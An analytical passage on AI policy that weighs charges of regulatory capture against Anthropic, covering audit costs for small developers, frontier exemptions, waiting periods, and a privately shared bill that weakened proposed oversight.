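Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Critics of Anthropic also use the term for the worry that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford. Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". When Amodei published the June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

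The worry about smaller rivals has a sound basis, because an audit that costs $10 million would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with sales of $10 billion, but 20% of the revenue of one with sales of $50 million. A rule that slows every company equally would also keep the leader ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

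Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, replies that Anthropic has long argued for well-considered regulation despite being accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. This reply concerns Anthropic's motives, which outsiders can't verify. A better reply is that the rules can exempt small companies. Hassabis would exempt any model below the frontier, which covers most start-ups and universities, and the FRONTIER Act's duties vary with a developer's size. Exempting models below the frontier doesn't help a small company that builds a frontier model, but its model could be as dangerous as any other, so publicly funding its audit would be fairer than waiving it.

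The waiting period would preserve the leader's position if every company waited at the same time. But the leader would also give up the most by waiting, because the company with the strongest model has the most to gain from using it to build the next one.

Capture in the usual sense, where a company weakens the rules that apply to it, seems the more serious risk. Anthropic's public plan would have kept developers from paying their evaluators and let the government block a model that failed. The bill it privately showed to lawmakers did neither. Weakening the rules this way would make more sense if the company wanted to protect its own releases than if it wanted to burden its rivals. After the draft leaked, outsiders had a chance to object, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite part of it.

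Karpf mainly asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, a question that applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere. Lawmakers need the companies' technical advice, because nobody else knows as much about how the newest models behave, but they can draft the rule for when a judge may stop a release themselves.
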